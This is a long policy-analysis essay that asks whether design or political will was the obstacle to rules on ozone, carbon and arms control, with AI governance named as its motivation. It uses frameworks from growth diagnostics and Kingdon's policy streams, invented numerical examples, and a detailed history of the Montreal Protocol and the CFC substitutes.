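# Was policy design or political will the obstacle? Ozone, carbon pricing, arms control and AI

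## How to tell whether design or will was the obstacle

Governments have often tried to restrict dangerous products or technologies, alone or by treaty, with very uneven results. People debating how to govern frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) keep citing a few precedents: the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, carbon pricing (a tax on greenhouse gas emissions, or a market in limited permits to emit), the nuclear test bans and arms limits, and the bans on chemical and biological weapons. The best-known cases have come to be labelled as problems of policy design (ozone), political will (carbon), or both (nuclear weapons).

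Whether people blame design or will usually determines which remedy they accept. If nobody has a workable rule, the money should go to engineers, inspectors and treaty lawyers. If a workable rule exists but those in power do not want it, more drafting will change little. Checking which diagnosis is right requires clearer terms than the debate usually has.

### Design and will

Design is everything that makes a rule workable. It includes the instrument, which may be a ban, a tax, a quota or a licence, and the supply of substitutes, which are products or processes that do the job of the restricted one without the harm. It also includes verification, the methods parties to an agreement use to check that the others comply. One such method is on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a place where a violation is possible or suspected. Verification is hardest for dual-use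 technology, which has both harmful or military uses and legitimate civilian ones, because the same building may serve either. Finally, design includes incentives to join and stay in, such as payments to poorer members or trade measures, which restrict trade with states that stay outside.

Political will is the readiness of those who can adopt or block a rule to accept the burdens it imposes. Hammergren complained in 1998 that the phrase is "never defined except by its absence", and later writers keep quoting her. *Understanding Change as Politics not Political Will*, a UK government note for development practitioners, adds that a lack of will is a convenient explanation when a programme underperforms. Blaming a lack of will is circular if the only evidence for that lack is that nothing happened.

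*Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) gives the most careful definition. It says political will exists when a sufficient set of decision makers, with a common understanding of a problem on the formal agenda, is committed to supporting a commonly perceived and potentially effective solution. The definition includes the solution because politicians can fake support, for example by passing a programme without funding it or studying a question until everyone has lost interest. That is useful for judging sincerity, but a definition of will that requires a workable solution cannot separate will from design, so that requirement has to be dropped here. What remains is close to an older definition by Brinkerhoff, which the paper also lists, in which will includes a commitment to sustain the costs of action over time.

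*Understanding 'Political Will'* reserves the term "political will" for the determination of a single political actor. Post and colleagues reject that usage because one person's determination decides an outcome only if that person is a dictator. They draw instead on the theory of veto players, the actors who must either agree to a change or be indifferent to it for it to happen. A blocking party is similarly a state, legislature, firm or group that can stop a rule by refusing it.

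Leaders and legislatures are the most obvious parties that can block a policy, and a small shift can turn one into a blocker overnight. In the American health-care reform of 2009 and 2010, which Post and colleagues use as their test case, supporters needed the president, a majority in both chambers and 60 senators to end debate. They lost the 60th vote in a single special election in Massachusetts and had to find another procedural route. Industry and the public mostly act indirectly, by changing what a leader or legislator is willing to accept, though a firm can block a rule directly if nobody else can carry it out. *Defining Public Will* (Raile, Raile and colleagues, 2014) argues that several publics exist at once and that a majority in a poll is not the same as public will.

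### The binding constraint

Most stalled rules have several shortcomings, so identifying one as *the* obstacle requires a further concept, which comes from development economics.

Many countries carried out the standard market reforms in the 1990s and then grew slowly anyway. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, proposed that reformers had removed some real obstacles while leaving the binding one in place. They gave the argument a formal statement. Let τⱼ be the size of some distortion j in the economy, such as a tariff, and let u be the welfare of the average citizen. Then

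du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ · ∂(μᵢˢ − μᵢᵖ)/∂τⱼ

Here λⱼ is the direct gain from a small reduction in distortion j. The sum covers side effects on every other distorted activity i, where μᵢˢ and μᵢᵖ are the values that society and private agents place on that activity. These side effects can cancel the gain. For example, if a country protects both a finished good and its parts, cutting only the tariff on parts makes the overprotected finished good even more profitable and may leave the country worse off. Since nobody can predict all these interactions, Hausmann and colleagues advise reformers to target the constraint with the largest λ.

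Their best example of how to find the obstacle compares Brazil and El Salvador. Both countries saved and invested little, so a checklist would include more saving for both. Prices showed that their problems were different. Around 1998, Brazil's overnight interest rate after inflation was above 30 percent, its foreign debt had reached 460 percent of exports, and foreign lenders were demanding a very large premium. Brazil was plainly short of savings. El Salvador had an investment-grade credit rating and the lowest real lending rates of 16 Latin American countries. When emigrants sent more money home, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment hardly changed. El Salvador lacked investments worth making, so more saving would have done little for it.

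For rules on dangerous technologies, the binding constraint is the missing factor that would do most to bring about action if it were supplied and nothing else changed. The warning about side effects also applies, because a strict limit on weapons without inspection may leave the party that complies worse off than no limit at all.

Growth diagnostics is harder to apply to politics because Senate votes and inspection clauses have no market prices, which provide the clearest evidence in economics. Even in economics, Mercer-Blackman objects in *Constraints to growth* that the method seldom yields priorities in practice, because an analyst can present almost any issue as a major constraint in some context. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, concedes that no one can ever be sure of having found the right constraint. He defends the method because it obliges people who recommend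 a reform to state which constraint they think binds and to produce evidence for it. That benefit is modest, but people who blame design or will for outcomes on ozone, carbon and nuclear weapons usually don't provide that much support for their claims.

### When problems, policies and politics meet

The political scientist John Kingdon gave a similar account in a 1984 book, which described three largely independent streams in a political system. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises them as the problem stream, in which people come to see a condition as one government must address; the policy stream, in which specialists develop proposals; and the politics stream of elections, interest groups and public mood. Change becomes possible when the three meet during a brief policy window. A crisis may open the window, or a policy entrepreneur, Kingdon's term for someone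 who invests effort in pushing a proposal, may help to open it.

The policy stream corresponds roughly to design and the politics stream to will. The problem stream corresponds to neither, but is best treated as an influence on will, because a government that doubts the harm will sacrifice little to prevent it.

In Kingdon's account, some policy proposals exist before any problem they might solve. He described specialists' ideas as floating in a "policy primeval soup" (quoted in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*), where people propose ideas, amend them and propose them again for years. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue that a solution may have to exist before policymakers turn to a problem, because their attention tends to shift before anyone can work out options from scratch. Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, distinguishes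 attaching a finished solution to a recognised problem from using a political moment, such as a change of government, to promote a favourite proposal.

Any one stream can therefore be missing while the others are present. Signé gives two invented cases. In one, researchers have a cheap school screening tool for mental health that worked in three pilot districts, but stigma keeps the problem out of politics and no politician champions it. In the other, a new governor is eager to build rural broadband, but nobody has good data on where it is missing or which solution is worth the money. A campaign for political support would help the screening tool but not the governor, who already has plenty of support and needs analysts.

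Kingdon wrote mainly about how issues reach the agenda, which is well short of adoption, so later scholars split the process. In the version by Herweg and colleagues, as Signé reports it, problem and policy first combine to produce a proposal, which then passes or fails in a separate decision window. Actors with veto power can block it in that second window. A treaty that negotiators have finished but legislatures have not approved is stuck at this stage.

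### An illustration with numbers

The following figures are invented and their unit is arbitrary. Let W be the largest political burden a party will accept for a rule. Let C be the burden the best available design would place on that party, after subtracting any payment for joining and any penalty for staying out. The party adopts the rule when W is at least C.

Suppose a rule fails because it needs 10 units of political will to pass (C = 10) and has only 6 (W = 6). A design that lowered C to 6 would get it through, as would an election or a disaster that raised W to 10, or a combination that brought both to 8. The gap alone therefore does not show which constraint binds. But suppose a firm is a year away from a substitute that would lower C to 5, while a year of campaigning would raise W only to 7. Design is then the binding constraint, even though will is also short.

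The extreme cases are easier to diagnose. A state that disarms while its rival secretly cheats may lose a war. If nobody can detect violations, C might be 100 for that state, and no realistic amount of will would be enough. If W is zero, only a rule whose benefits at least equal its burdens will pass.

A treaty needs the condition to hold for every blocking party separately. Take three states whose consent is essential:

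| State | W | C | Adopts? | C if B pays D 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | yes | 10 |
| B | 9 | 6 | yes | 8 |
| D | 3 | 5 | no | 3 |

Total willingness is 24 and total cost is 21, but the treaty still fails because D refuses. If B pays D 2 units, all three states can accept. This new clause changes the design by moving part of the cost to B, which was already willing to bear it, while every state's will stays the same.

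Negotiators sometimes do better by changing who can block a decision. Post and colleagues describe how the US Congress dealt with surplus military bases in the late 1980s. Everyone agreed that the country had too many, but the representatives of each threatened town found ways to save theirs. Congress then set up a commission to draw up a list of bases to close, which the president and Congress could accept or stop only as a whole. Members were presumably as attached to their own bases as before, but they could no longer veto individual closures.

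Free-riding means benefiting from other parties' restraint without sharing the burden. It lowers W, because a state that expects to benefit anyway has little reason to contribute. *Understanding Change as Politics not Political Will* recommends treating many supposed failures of will as collective action problems, in which each party would gain from joint action but none wants to go first. A state with a low W may therefore be indifferent to the harm, or it may care a good deal but be waiting for others to act. If it is waiting, trade measures could get it to join.

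Signing a treaty is fairly weak evidence of will, because the burdens mostly come later and a different body often has to approve them. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, signing a treaty that requires ratification shows a state's willingness to continue the process and obliges it in good faith not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but does not bind it to the terms. A state consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, usually after seeking whatever approval it needs at home. The treaty enters into force, and starts to bind the states that have consented, typically once a fixed number have done so. Some treaties also require certain states to be among them, which makes those states blocking parties under the treaty's own text.

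### Three tests

Historians can look up who proposed what, when, and how opponents replied. Three tests use that record to assess W and C, which no one can look up directly.

The availability test is whether a workable proposal existed while governments failed to act. If one did, lack of will is the more likely obstacle. But given Kingdon's soup, some proposal nearly always exists and its supporters nearly always call it workable, so the verdict depends on what counts as workable. In the case of American pension reform, Post and colleagues note that raising taxes and cutting benefits would arithmetically close the funding gap, but that neither party could survive the voters' reaction. They conclude that no viable solution was available. By the definitions above, a solution was available and will was missing. The test can also mislead when no proposal exists, because the problem may have been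 hard or no government may have cared enough to fund work on it. Post and colleagues count the allocation of analytical resources among the signs of commitment.

The change test asks which factor changed shortly before action began or collapsed. It rests on a line from Rodrik's slides: "A constant cannot explain a change." If a design had been available for ten years and a treaty followed within months of a change of government, the design is a poor explanation of the timing, though it may still have been necessary. Several factors also tend to change together, since a disaster that frightens voters also increases research funding. The main constraint can also change over time. In Hausmann and colleagues' account, the Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, then ran into a banking crisis as weak institutions that had mattered little at first began to hold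 it back. Similarly, a rule once delayed by design problems may later stall for lack of political will, so the test needs repeating for each stage of a long case.

The objection test is whether opponents accepted a rule once their stated technical objection was met, or raised another. It is the most direct of the three tests because it uses the opponents' own behavior as evidence. An opponent with W near zero can complain about C indefinitely, so a series of new objections, each raised after the last was met, suggests that the objections were pretexts. It isn't proof, because solving one real flaw may expose another, and different opponents within the same government may sincerely hold different objections. Acceptance can also be misleading, since a government may sign and then underfund the inspectorate.

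Bargaining makes it even harder to tell why a government refuses a deal. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, separates the technical problem of proving compliance without exposing secrets from the prior question of whether rivals are open to a deal at all. He adds that a government that looks eager for an agreement invites the other side to demand concessions, either in that agreement or in an unrelated dispute. It may therefore withhold consent it is ready to give, which looks the same to outsiders as a lack of will.

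All three tests are hard to apply because design and will influence each other. A rule requires less political will when a cheap substitute exists. A government determined to act can also bring about the substitute, by funding the research or by announcing a ban that gives industry time to find one. Rodrik warns that in economics the best remedy may lie in an area that never looked like the binding constraint. The date a design became available is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. One also has to find out who paid for the work and whether they already expected a rule when they did.

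## The Montreal Protocol: how the ozone treaty was made to work

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, first restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial gases, and later grew to cover nearly all the chemicals known to thin the ozone layer. People who describe ozone as a design problem are usually thinking of the treaty's rules. But those rules came thirteen years after the first scientific warning, and for much of that time the obstacle was something other than policy design.

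### From the first warning to the Vienna Convention

Chemical companies began selling CFCs around 1930 to replace refrigerator coolants that were toxic or flammable. CFCs were cheap and hardly reacted with anything, so manufacturers also put them into air conditioners, foams, solvents and spray cans. In 1973 Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, and his postdoctoral researcher Mario Molina began investigating where the gases ended up.

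MIT Technology Review's *Remembering the Montreal Protocol* (2007) explains what they found. CFCs rise unchanged through the lower atmosphere. Once they are above most of the ozone layer, which lies roughly 15 to 30 kilometres up, strong sunlight splits them and releases chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys a molecule of ozone (O₃), and the second frees the chlorine atom to destroy another. Together they turn ozone and a loose oxygen atom into ordinary oxygen without using up any chlorine, which is why small amounts of CFCs could do so much damage. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer and cataracts, and probably poorer harvests and fisheries.

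In June 1974, Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. According to Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, it got little publicity until a large chemistry conference that September. Spray cans then became the obvious target. Rowland later recalled that they accounted for about two-thirds of CFC use in the early 1970s, and a pump-action spray did the same job. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries took similar steps. Germany asked for a ban across the European Community but did not get one. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, describes the national bans as essentially free, so they are weak evidence of political will.

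Refrigeration, foams and solvents were harder to regulate. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to freeze CFC use outside aerosols, and American industry blocked it. The Reagan administration, which took office the next year, disliked regulation in general. Opponents also had a respectable argument, because the science was uncertain. The atmospheric models of the time were very sensitive to their assumptions. Haas notes that projected harm to public health was 90 percent greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5 percent a year than if they grew by 1.2 percent.

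Governments nonetheless began treaty talks under the United Nations Environment Programme. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a worldwide aerosol ban. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which its own producers could easily meet because they had spare capacity. Each side was proposing a rule it already followed, and neither would accept the other's. Because of this deadlock, the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained no controls, and its parties promised only research and "appropriate measures". Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, approves of this modest wording because it left later negotiators free to set targets for particular chemicals instead of arguing over a safe level of ozone.

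Two months later three British scientists, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, reported very large losses of ozone over Antarctica. This "ozone hole" alarmed people in a way that model projections had not. But scientists did not firmly attribute it to CFCs until March 1988, six months after governments had signed the Protocol, so diplomats negotiated the treaty without proof of what had caused the damage.

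### Washington, London and Paris

US officials disagreed about the protocol well into 1987. In November 1986 the State Department issued principles that called for a freeze and then a gradual phase-out. The EPA took the same side, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had endorsed international limits that year. Other officials wanted to wait, and newspapers reported that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel would rather have people wear hats, sunglasses and sunscreen.

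President Reagan decided in favour of a treaty. Dugoua, drawing on the memoir of the chief US negotiator, Richard Benedick, describes this as an unexpected decision to overrule his own administration, and mentions the suggestion that Reagan's two operations for skin cancer influenced him. That is plausible but almost impossible to check. Pressure from Congress is better documented. Senator John Chafee had introduced legislation on CFCs, and at a hearing in May 1987 he asked Benedick whether it had helped him negotiate. Benedick said yes, though it would have been hard to give the senator any other answer.

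The United States may also have had little to lose. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists reasons why ozone was easier than most global problems: people understood the risk of skin cancer, reasonable substitutes existed, and the calculated benefits of action exceeded the costs for most countries, so some influential states had reason to act even alone. How ready the substitutes were is disputed. If the United States did have a standing interest in action, that interest fails the change test, because it would have existed in 1981 too.

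Haas gives more weight to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who gathered the evidence, passed it to governments and companies, and in some cases took over the channels for making decisions. He argues that they changed the situation for every other government and firm by winning over the United States and DuPont. This explanation fits the timing better. But his account rests on more than thirty-five interviews, and people who took part in a success may overstate their role in it.

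European producers held out longer. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), names the French firm Atochem among those that opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. Britain was the most prominent opponent among governments. Part of its influence came from a rule that the past, present and future holders of the Community's rotating presidency jointly drafted the Community's positions. Britain left this group in 1987, and Belgium, Denmark and Germany, which all favoured strong controls, then led the talks.

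An accident of the calendar changed who wrote the proposal, but Britain could still have blocked a common position because, as Haas points out, the full committee worked by consensus. Concessions made it easier for Britain to accept one. The Americans had wanted an eventual phase-out but settled for a cut of half, and the Community won the right to meet its consumption limits jointly, so its members could go on trading CFCs among themselves.

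European governments became enthusiastic only after the signing. By then the evidence of March 1988 had arrived, a British scientific review group was reporting directly to ministers, and Margaret Thatcher had taken up the subject. In March 1989 the twelve Community members agreed to ban CFCs. The producers declared their support shortly after the signing. Falkner observes that they could have tried to sabotage the treaty country by country, as firms often do, but instead pooled their safety testing of alternatives. The US Senate approved the Protocol unanimously, as Reagan noted in the ratification statement that opens *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007).

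### What the parties signed

Twenty-four countries negotiated the original deal in September 1987. It covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related gases used in fire extinguishers. Industrialised countries were to freeze CFCs at their 1986 level, then cut them by 20 percent, and reach a 50 percent cut by 1998. The Protocol weights each gas by its power to destroy ozone and limits the total for the group, so a country can start with whichever gas is cheapest to give up.

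The limits apply separately to production and to consumption, and consumption has a special meaning:

consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that makes 100 tonnes, exports 30 and imports 10 therefore consumes 80. With only a production limit, a country could close its factories and import the same gas from a state outside the treaty, and with only a consumption limit, it could keep making any amount for export. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the double limit reduces leakage (the shift of a restricted activity to countries outside an agreement) and, with it, the profit from staying outside.

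Parties report their own production, imports and exports every year, and no international inspectors visit chemical plants to verify the figures. Monitoring stations provide a partial independent check by measuring CFCs, which mix through the atmosphere. They can detect a large violation, but only after the gas has escaped. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one common CFC had been rising for several years although reported production was close to zero. Later work traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

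### Why staying out stopped paying

The best-known part of the design is the ban on trade with non-parties in the controlled substances and in products that contain them, such as refrigerators. The negotiators also meant to cover products that are made with CFCs but don't contain any, until experts judged that impracticable.

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, has argued since the 1990s that this ban changed the kind of problem governments faced. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) presents a general model, which can be simplified to ten identical countries. Suppose that using CFCs freely is worth 5 to a country, and that each country that gives them up produces a benefit of 2 for every country, itself included. Barrett and Dannenberg use these two values in their experiment. Suppose also that open trade is worth 2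 per trading partner.

Without a trade ban, the treaty faces an ordinary free-rider problem. A country that joins gives up 5 and gets back 2, so staying out is better by 3, whatever the others do. If all ten stay out, each ends up with 23 (5 from CFCs and 18 from trade), compared with 38 if all ten joined.

Suppose members now stop trading with non-members. If k other countries have joined, a country that joins gets 2(k + 1) from the ozone layer and 2k from trade with other members. A country that stays out gets 5 from CFCs, 2k from the ozone layer and 2(9 − k) from trade with other non-members.

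| Others already in (k) | Join, no ban | Stay out, no ban | Join, with ban | Stay out, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 23 | 2 | 23 |
| 3 | 26 | 29 | 14 | 23 |
| 5 | 30 | 33 | 22 | 23 |
| 6 | 32 | 35 | 26 | 23 |
| 9 | 38 | 41 | 38 | 23 |

With the ban, the first few members do terribly. The sixth country still loses by joining, but the seventh and every country after it gain. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* makes the same point about refrigerants, saying that each new member shrank the market left to those outside.

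The ban thus produces two stable outcomes, one with every country in and one with every country out, but does not by itself move countries from the second to the first. A separate clause was meant to do that. The Protocol would take effect only after at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986 had ratified it, so a government could ratify early without the risk of being bound in a small, isolated club. The equivalent in the example would be a treaty that binds nobody until seven countries have joined. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret the Protocol's threshold in this way.

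The argument assumes that trade is worth enough and that members are willing to impose the ban. If each partner were worth only 0.3, a country facing nine members would get 22.7 by joining and 23 by staying out, and the ban would fail. Members might not be willing to impose it, since they lose trade as well. Barrett answers that governments feared leakage and so had their own reasons to shut out CFC goods from non-members. They would not have the same reasons to impose an across-the-board trade penalty.

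According to Barrett, the parties never had to apply the trade ban. That makes his explanation hard to test, because countries that joined out of fear of the ban look the same as countries that joined because it was cheap. The most direct evidence comes from *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* (Wagner, 2016), which uses ratification dates to estimate whether one government's decision sped up or delayed others. Barrett and Dannenberg report Wagner's finding that early ratifications caused later ones because of the trade restriction. His model allows for the most obvious rival explanation for a rush of ratifications, that membership became more attractive to everybody over time. His finding is still an inference from dates, and governments rarely record that a trade threat moved them to join.

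In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory version, groups voted on whether to link trade to the public good. When a single vote was enough to force the link, groups tried it more often but frequently failed to coordinate. The Protocol's negotiators had chosen the other arrangement tested, in which the link needed a majority large enough to pass the tipping point. Under that rule, groups tried the link less often, but it worked more often and left the players better off overall.

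### Time and money for poorer countries

Developing countries used few CFCs in 1987 and expected to use many more as their people bought refrigerators. The original Protocol let those with low consumption per person delay their cuts by ten years. China and India did not think this was enough and stayed out.

At the London meeting in 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of poorer ones, the extra expense of complying. Contributions follow the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget, and by 2009 they had passed $2.5 billion. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both governments had said the problem was money, and they accepted the rule when others offered to pay, which is about as clear a result as the objection test gives.

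The fund and the trade ban reinforce each other. Suppose the tenth country in the example values free use of CFCs at 25 instead of 5. If the other nine join, it gets 38 by joining and 43 by staying out, so the ban alone won't persuade it to join, but adding any payment above 5 will. Without the ban, it would get 61 by staying out, and the payment needed would rise to 23. The nine members would willingly pay the smaller sum, since the tenth country's entry is worth 4 to each of them. Barrett also considers the combination fairer than the threat alone, because compensation leaves developing countries no worse off than they would be without a treaty.

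*Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic analysis, argues that poorer countries failed to exploit a strong bargaining position over payments and that the ten-year delay made the agreement unstable. The first point may well be right, but the agreement did not collapse. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, the worldwide phase-out of CFCs came in 2010, about fifteen years after the phase-out in developed countries.

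### How the targets tightened

A 50 percent cut would not have saved the ozone layer, and the treaty's later success owes much to how easily the parties could change it. An amendment, which might add a new chemical, binds only the countries that ratify it. An adjustment speeds up the schedule for a chemical already on the list, and it binds every party some months after the meeting that adopts it, without new ratification. The parties aim for consensus but can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote if a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others are in favour, so no single state or legislature can block it.

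In London in 1990, the parties replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the deadline up to 1996 and added hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which deplete ozone less and which industry was using as replacements. By Barrett's count, the parties had amended or adjusted the Protocol seven times by 1998.

Before setting a target, the parties take advice from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, whose members come largely from the industries concerned, their technical standards bodies and their regulators. Barrett sees two advantages in this. The people who must carry out a cut have already said that it is feasible. And a company that invents an alternative can expect the treaty to create a market for it, because the parties can ban the old chemical once the panel finds that the alternative works. The OECD, a group of mostly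 rich countries, counted the formal use of scientific and technical advice among the treaty's main legal innovations, along with the fund, the tightening procedure and the handling of non-compliance.

Falkner has more reservations about the result. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so the companies that did the research largely determined what regulators believed to be possible, an influence he calls technological power. The companies favoured close chemical relatives of CFCs, and they expanded production of one HCFC even though scientists warned as early as 1988 that it might soon become unacceptable. The parties to the treaty then spent years phasing out a replacement they had allowed to spread. Interests shifted as a result, and by the early 1990s most European governments wanted faster limits on such substitutes while the Americans were more cautious.

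### Results and the Kigali Amendment

Dugoua calculates from United Nations data that CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80 percent within a decade of the signing. In their 2022 assessment, the UN's environment and weather agencies estimated that countries had phased out nearly 99 percent of controlled ozone-depleting substances. If countries keep their present policies, they expect ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Recovery is slow because CFCs already in the air last for decades. HCFCs have peaked too, and the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* cites a study that found the first recorded fall in their atmospheric level, of three-quarters of a percentage point.

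Most of these chemicals also trap heat, so the treaty reduced greenhouse gas emissions too, an effect few people had planned. Barrett cites an estimate that by 2007 it had cut them four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, was meant to. But hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), one family of substitutes, are powerful greenhouse gases, and their use grew as CFC use fell. They contain no chlorine and don't damage ozone.

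Barrett proposed in 2009 that governments either extend the Montreal Protocol to HFCs or write a separate treaty modelled on it. They chose to extend it. The Kigali Amendment, which the parties adopted in Rwanda in 2016 and which took effect in 2019, applies nearly all of the protocol's existing mechanisms to gases that do not harm ozone. Countries cut production and consumption in steps, eventually by 80 to 85 percent, with richer countries due to finish in 2036 and developing ones in the mid-2040s. The Multilateral Fund helps pay for the cuts, and from 2033 parties must stop trading HFCs with states that have not joined. Because Kigali is an amendment, each country had to ratify it. The US Senate did not approve it until September 2022, when it voted 69 to 27 in favour. American chemical and air-conditioning manufacturers had lobbied for approval.

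## Did substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals come before the treaty or because of it?

The rich countries were due to stop making CFCs for nearly all uses within nine years of signing the Montreal Protocol. One common explanation for that speed is that industry already had substitutes, so the treaty cost little and confirmed a change under way. Another is that firms developed the substitutes because the treaty forced them to. Which explanation is right affects what people should learn from ozone, since a government that thinks substitutes must come first will wait for an invention before it regulates.

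### Why DuPont changed its position

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. When scientists linked the gases to ozone loss, the company began looking for replacements, and Falkner estimates that it spent about $70 million on the search in the second half of the decade. According to Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, DuPont had identified HFC-134a, a refrigerant without chlorine, as a replacement by 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. He finds it unsurprising that the company later supported regulation.

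The dates don't fit that explanation very well. In 1980, the year of the patent, DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users that fought the EPA's plan to limit CFCs outside aerosols. Soon afterwards DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. For about six years it had a promising molecule but opposed the rule that would have created a market for that molecule.

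The obstacle was price. Manufacturers estimated around 1981 that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and customers would not pay that while they could still buy CFCs. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain what changed in 1986. After the discovery of the ozone hole, EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85 percent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from accumulating. That June, two DuPont scientists began to assess the effects of growing CFC production, using models and assumptions similar to those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report. Nearly every scenario showed significant ozone loss. Joe Steed, one of the scientists, and the director of the Alliance came to believe that strict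 American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted first. DuPont already knew that unilateral regulation could hurt American producers, whereas an international limit would at least bind everyone. US manufacturers had lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the American aerosol ban, while their European competitors went on selling CFCs for spray cans.

Maxwell and Briscoe also argue that DuPont expected to make more money from the substitutes. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity, and inflation-adjusted CFC prices had hardly changed in more than a decade. The substitutes were projected to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs. Making them would take hundreds of millions of dollars and sophisticated chemical engineering, which would keep most competitors out. Users would probably accept the higher price because the refrigerant is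 a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. DuPont still needed a worldwide market for the expensive substitutes, and only governments could create one.

The profit motive is plausible, but it can't explain the timing by itself. CFCs had been a poor business since the late 1970s, and DuPont had been well placed in substitutes for just as long. What had changed was the threat of regulation. CFCs also brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue. Edward Parson, who wrote a detailed history of the ozone treaty, doubts that the company accepted the Protocol to raise its profits. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, finds a profit motive hard to dismiss. DuPont's officials said they had followed the science.

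The plan only partly worked. Electronics firms stopped using CFC solvents without waiting for DuPont's replacement, which undercut the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall that producers stood to make from scarcer CFCs and limited several of the substitutes.

### Did technology set the pace of the treaty?

In her book *Ozone Discourses* (1994), the political scientist Karen Litfin compares the problem to the chicken and the egg. In a passage that Pielke quotes, she writes that there could be no substitutes without regulation, but many people also believed that "without the promise of substitutes there could be no regulation". Negotiators in 1987 needed some confidence that substitutes would arrive, but they did not need a finished product.

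That confidence depended largely on companies, so Falkner objects to the common description of the Protocol as "technology-forcing", in which governments set a standard and firms merely adapt to it. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Falkner argues that DuPont could have defended the Protocol's 50 percent cut as a reasonable compromise, as most CFC users did, and that its decision made a complete phase-out politically thinkable. Two years later, in London, the European Community wanted to end CFC use by 1997 and the United States by 2000. The German producer Hoechst had said it could meet an early date, but DuPont doubted that 1997 was possible, and the parties chose 2000.

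His comparison of the industries that used CFCs is better evidence, because the treaty treated them all alike and they behaved very differently:

- European aerosol makers at first hoped for a chemical close to CFCs. Within about two years they had switched to hydrocarbons, which needed new equipment but turned out to be cheaper.
- Electronics firms had called the solvent CFC-113 essential. AT&T and a partner announced a replacement derived from natural products in 1988, and other firms found ways to avoid cleaning circuit boards at all. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.
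- Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners waited for the chemical companies. Their use of ozone-depleting substances rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990.

The treaty's wording cannot explain these differences. Falkner attributes them to technical difficulty and to how closely each industry depended on its chemical suppliers. But two of the three industries began to change only after the treaty was signed, and electronics firms had recently insisted they couldn't. Falkner's evidence shows that companies chose how to comply and influenced how fast the limits tightened, but not that they would have done the work without a limit.

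### Dugoua's test

Dugoua made the first quantitative attempt to find out whether the treaty caused the innovation. The figures here come from her 2023 working paper. The *Review of Economics and Statistics* published the study in 2025 with an almost identical abstract.

She began with 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Twelve came from an industry-backed assessment of December 1988 and two from histories of the treaty. She then searched American patents and about 1.8 million scientific articles for every known English name of each molecule (HCFC-22 has 39 other names). She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one of the molecules. The number of patents per year was low and flat until 1987 and then climbed steeply.

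A rise after 1987 could have other causes, such as a general boom in chemical research. Dugoua therefore compared CFC substitutes with chemicals that such a boom would also affect but the treaty would not. She used hazardous air pollutants, which are industrial chemicals, such as benzene and formaldehyde, that American law lists because they harm health. They have many of the same industrial uses as CFC substitutes but no connection with ozone. She excluded three pollutants that companies had proposed as CFC replacements.

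Her main method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group of interest:

effect = (substitutes after − substitutes before) − (pollutants after − pollutants before)

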